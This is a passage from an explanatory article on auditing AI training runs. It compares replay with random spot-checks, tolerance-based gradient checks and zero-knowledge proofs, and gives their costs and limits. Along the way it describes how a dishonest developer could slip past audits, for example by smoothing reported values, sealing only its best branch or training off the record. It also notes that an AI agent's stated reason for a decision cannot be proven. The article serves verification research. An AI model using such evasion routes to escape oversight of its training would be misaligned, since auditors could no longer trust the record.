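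Reproducibility also means that a rollback alone can't get training past a loss spike. In the K2-Horizon run, training sometimes got past a spike after a deep rollback, probably because rounding differences had time to grow. In OPEN-1B, the same checkpoint, data and settings always lead to the same spike, so the team would have to change something to get past it, and the change would affect the fingerprints. Chance therefore couldn't explain a rerun that avoided the spike.

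Donaghy and colleagues list only the final run's checkpoints, data and code as released material. An auditor can replay any step of that run, but not the earlier runs in which the team found the attention and rounding faults that shaped the final recipe. The team describes those earlier runs in prose and plots their gradient norms. The attention fault appeared in a run that had already covered more than a quarter of the final run's length. The team found the rounding fault by replacing one component after another until the instability disappeared.

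### How many steps to check

If a run has N steps, k of them are wrong, and the auditor replays s steps chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every checked step is correct. In an example from *ReplayAudit*, checking 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of finding an error if one step is wrong, 22.8% if five are wrong, and 40.9% if ten are wrong.

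The formula gives much better odds of catching lasting changes. Suppose a developer secretly used a different learning rate for 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run. Checking 300 random steps would find this about 95% of the time. If the developer altered just one step, the same 300 checks would find it only 0.3% of the time. That one step changes all the later weights, but each later step can still be a correct calculation from the altered weights, so replaying those later steps reveals nothing wrong.

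An auditor can try to do better by checking suspicious steps more often. *ReplayAudit* ranks steps by how unusual their loss changes and update sizes are. It takes about 80% of the sample from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from the remaining steps. The ranking only affects which steps are chosen, and a step passes or fails based on its replay.

Xia and colleagues tested this on 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, with five wrong steps per run and three random seeds. When the fault was a learning rate four times too high, 9 of the 15 wrong steps ranked in the top 15%. When the fault was a skipped update, only 1 of 15 did, fewer than the two or so expected from a random order.

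They then measured what this does to the cost of an audit, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 steps. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of picking at least one wrong step:

| Planted fault | Checks, purely random | Checks, with the ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at five steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at ten steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
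| Five skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The researchers calculated these numbers using the positions of the faults, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A dishonest company could also report smoother values to keep its wrong steps out of the top group. Purely random checks are therefore a safer default, especially for changes that last hundreds of steps and are easy to find anyway.

### Allowing for different hardware

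Requiring bit-identical results either slows training down or limits who can audit it. An auditor can instead accept small differences, as in Proof-of-Learning, a system from 2021. The developer saved intermediate weights, and the auditor replayed some stretches of training, mainly those with the largest updates. The auditor then measured how far the resulting weights were from the saved ones. But *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* points out that this comparison is not robust, because the allowance for hardware differences leaves room for forged records. Proof-of-Learning is now mostly of historical interest, although newer systems still save intermediate states and replay selected stretches.

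*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights. The auditor replays a stretch of training, then computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the weights the company reported. If the two sets of weights are nearly the same, so are the gradients.

To set the tolerance, the researchers replayed honest training on ten types of graphics processor, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. For each entry of the gradient, they recorded the largest difference caused by hardware alone. The tolerance is a set of limits on how these differences are distributed, such as one for the median and another for the 90th percentile. A single overall limit could miss a large change confined to a small part of the network. The researchers tripled the limits when applying them.

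Before it was tripled, the tolerance wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. The tripled limits worked well in most tests with different text lengths, layers or processors, but limits set on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1% of honest stretches on another dataset. Because one failed stretch is enough to fail the company, an honest company with 25 checked stretches would fail about 24% of the time at that rate, if false rejections were independent.

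*OVIG* added an estimated 14.3% to the computation when a committee of five auditors checked 5% of the run in stretches of 2,000 steps, not counting the work of setting the tolerance. Saving the state only every 2,000 steps reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. These figures are for training about 25 million parameters of a larger model. In pretraining, where all the weights change, rounding differences might grow much further over 2,000 steps, so the tolerance would need to be tested again.

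*OVIG* caught all the simple forms of cheating that Su and colleagues tried, including leaving out a tenth of each batch, which produced differences more than a thousand times the tolerance. None of these tests changed the learning rate, so it is unclear how large a change to it would stay within the tolerance. The company has to follow a learning-rate schedule, data order and random seeds that the client published beforehand. If an engineer wanted to lower the rate halfway through, the company and the client would need a way to amend the published plan, and *OVIG* does not describe one.

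### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay requires the developer to show the auditor its weights and data. The developer can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets the auditor confirm the result of a calculation without repeating it or seeing its secret inputs.

To make a cryptographic proof, the developer's program rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. The developer then commits to all the values in the equations and answers random challenges that false values would almost certainly fail. Matrix multiplications consist of long sums. A method called sumcheck halves the number of terms in a sum each round, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Functions such as exponentials are hard to express in equations, so the proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

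Several systems now do this for language models, but they prove different things. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) prove individual steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished checkpoint does on text that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. FlashProve, built by Anthropic and its partners, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

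| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Cost of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A checkpoint's score on chosen text | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations |
| FlashProve | One reply | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | About 72 times the normal computation |

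*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that proving a training step with *VeriLoRA* takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a month of training would take about 83 years on the same processors. One reason is that many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits, while AI processors are fastest with 8 or 16. A proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, *VeriLoRA* uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so it has to work through the layers one at a time.

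Checking a proof is much faster than making one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop checked a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds. Making the individual proofs, at 17 seconds per step, would have taken about 47 hours.

Proving how a model was trained is harder than proving how it generated a reply, because training runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves random choices, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes. Existing proofs also simplify training. *VeriLoRA* describes an update that subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, without Adam's running averages. The learning rate is a declared input, so a proof for 0.0001 would fail if the developer had used 0.0003. To cover a learning-rate schedule, the developer would only have to declare a different value at each step.

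*zkLLMPoT* avoids most of the computation because its proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model. The proof therefore takes the same amount of computation for a run of a thousand steps as for one of a million, but a proof about the final checkpoint doesn't reveal changes made during the run. In principle, a developer could use the method on earlier checkpoints to prove the held-out losses that triggered a plateau rule. However, the proof uses weights rounded to whole numbers, and PyTorch's plateau rule can depend on a 0.01% difference in the loss, so the rounding might change whether the rule is triggered.

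### A proposal for the largest runs

Cryptographic proofs may become much cheaper. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) cite an earlier estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. They propose a design they expect would add only about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away.

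Most of the saving comes from proving less of the calculation. During training, the developer publishes fingerprints of selected intermediate results. When an auditor challenges a step, the developer reruns it on ordinary processors, and the proof checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation against those fingerprints. The proof would also check the floating-point arithmetic the processors use, whereas earlier proofs check a whole-number approximation.

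The developer could still invent a consistent set of fingerprints for training that never happened. The design therefore includes devices that record fingerprints of the traffic between machines, preferably devices that the auditor owns. Storage is a smaller problem. A 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so saving the weights from the latest 100 steps requires 81 terabytes. To check older steps, the developer would have to keep far more saved weights or replay training from older checkpoints.

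The overhead estimate covers only the developer's extra work during training, not the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured parts of the design, such as the overhead of deterministic calculations, but they list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Trinity Large. So far, replay is the only one of these methods that anyone has used on a complete pretraining run, and the model was small.

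### What replay can confirm about a change

Scheduled changes are the simplest to check. OPEN-1B's batch size doubles after 360 billion tokens, at about step 76,700, where the published formula gives a learning rate of about 0.000055. An auditor can replay a step on each side of the change with the scheduled settings. If the original run had used a different learning rate, its weight fingerprints would almost certainly differ from the replay's. Replay can't show that the formula existed before the run, so an auditor still needs a dated commitment for that.

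With rule-based feedback, replay can confirm both the trigger and the response. For OPEN-1B's skip rule, for instance, the auditor can recompute the gradient norm and check that the weights stayed the same. Such events are so rare that a random sample would probably miss them. Auditors should replay every declared trigger, if there are few enough, and use random checks to look for undeclared changes. They should also replay some steps where the measurements came close to the threshold and the rule did nothing. For a plateau rule, they can recompute the held-out loss from the checkpoints without repeating the training in between.

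Replay can confirm the effect of a discretionary change but not the reason for it. With the right checkpoints from *Gaperon*'s smallest model, an auditor could confirm the cut in the learning rate and recompute the test scores that the engineers gave as their reason. Flat scores would make that explanation plausible, but the engineers might also have cut the rate because they were running out of time on the cluster.

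Sealing a note about the decision together with the step's record would show that nobody rewrote the note later, though the note could have been misleading from the start. If an AI agent made the decision, a proof like FlashProve's could show which model wrote the recommendation, but not that the stated reason was the real one.

Replaying the final model's history also doesn't reveal discarded branches. In *ReplayAudit*, the company hands over the seal after the last step, so it could train several versions and seal only the best one. Publishing each fingerprint as soon as the step finishes would make this harder. If training went back from step 50,120 to step 50,000 and continued with a lower learning rate, the public list would contain two different fingerprints for step 50,001. A developer could still train other versions on a separate cluster without publishing anything about them, and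 replaying the published run would not reveal them.
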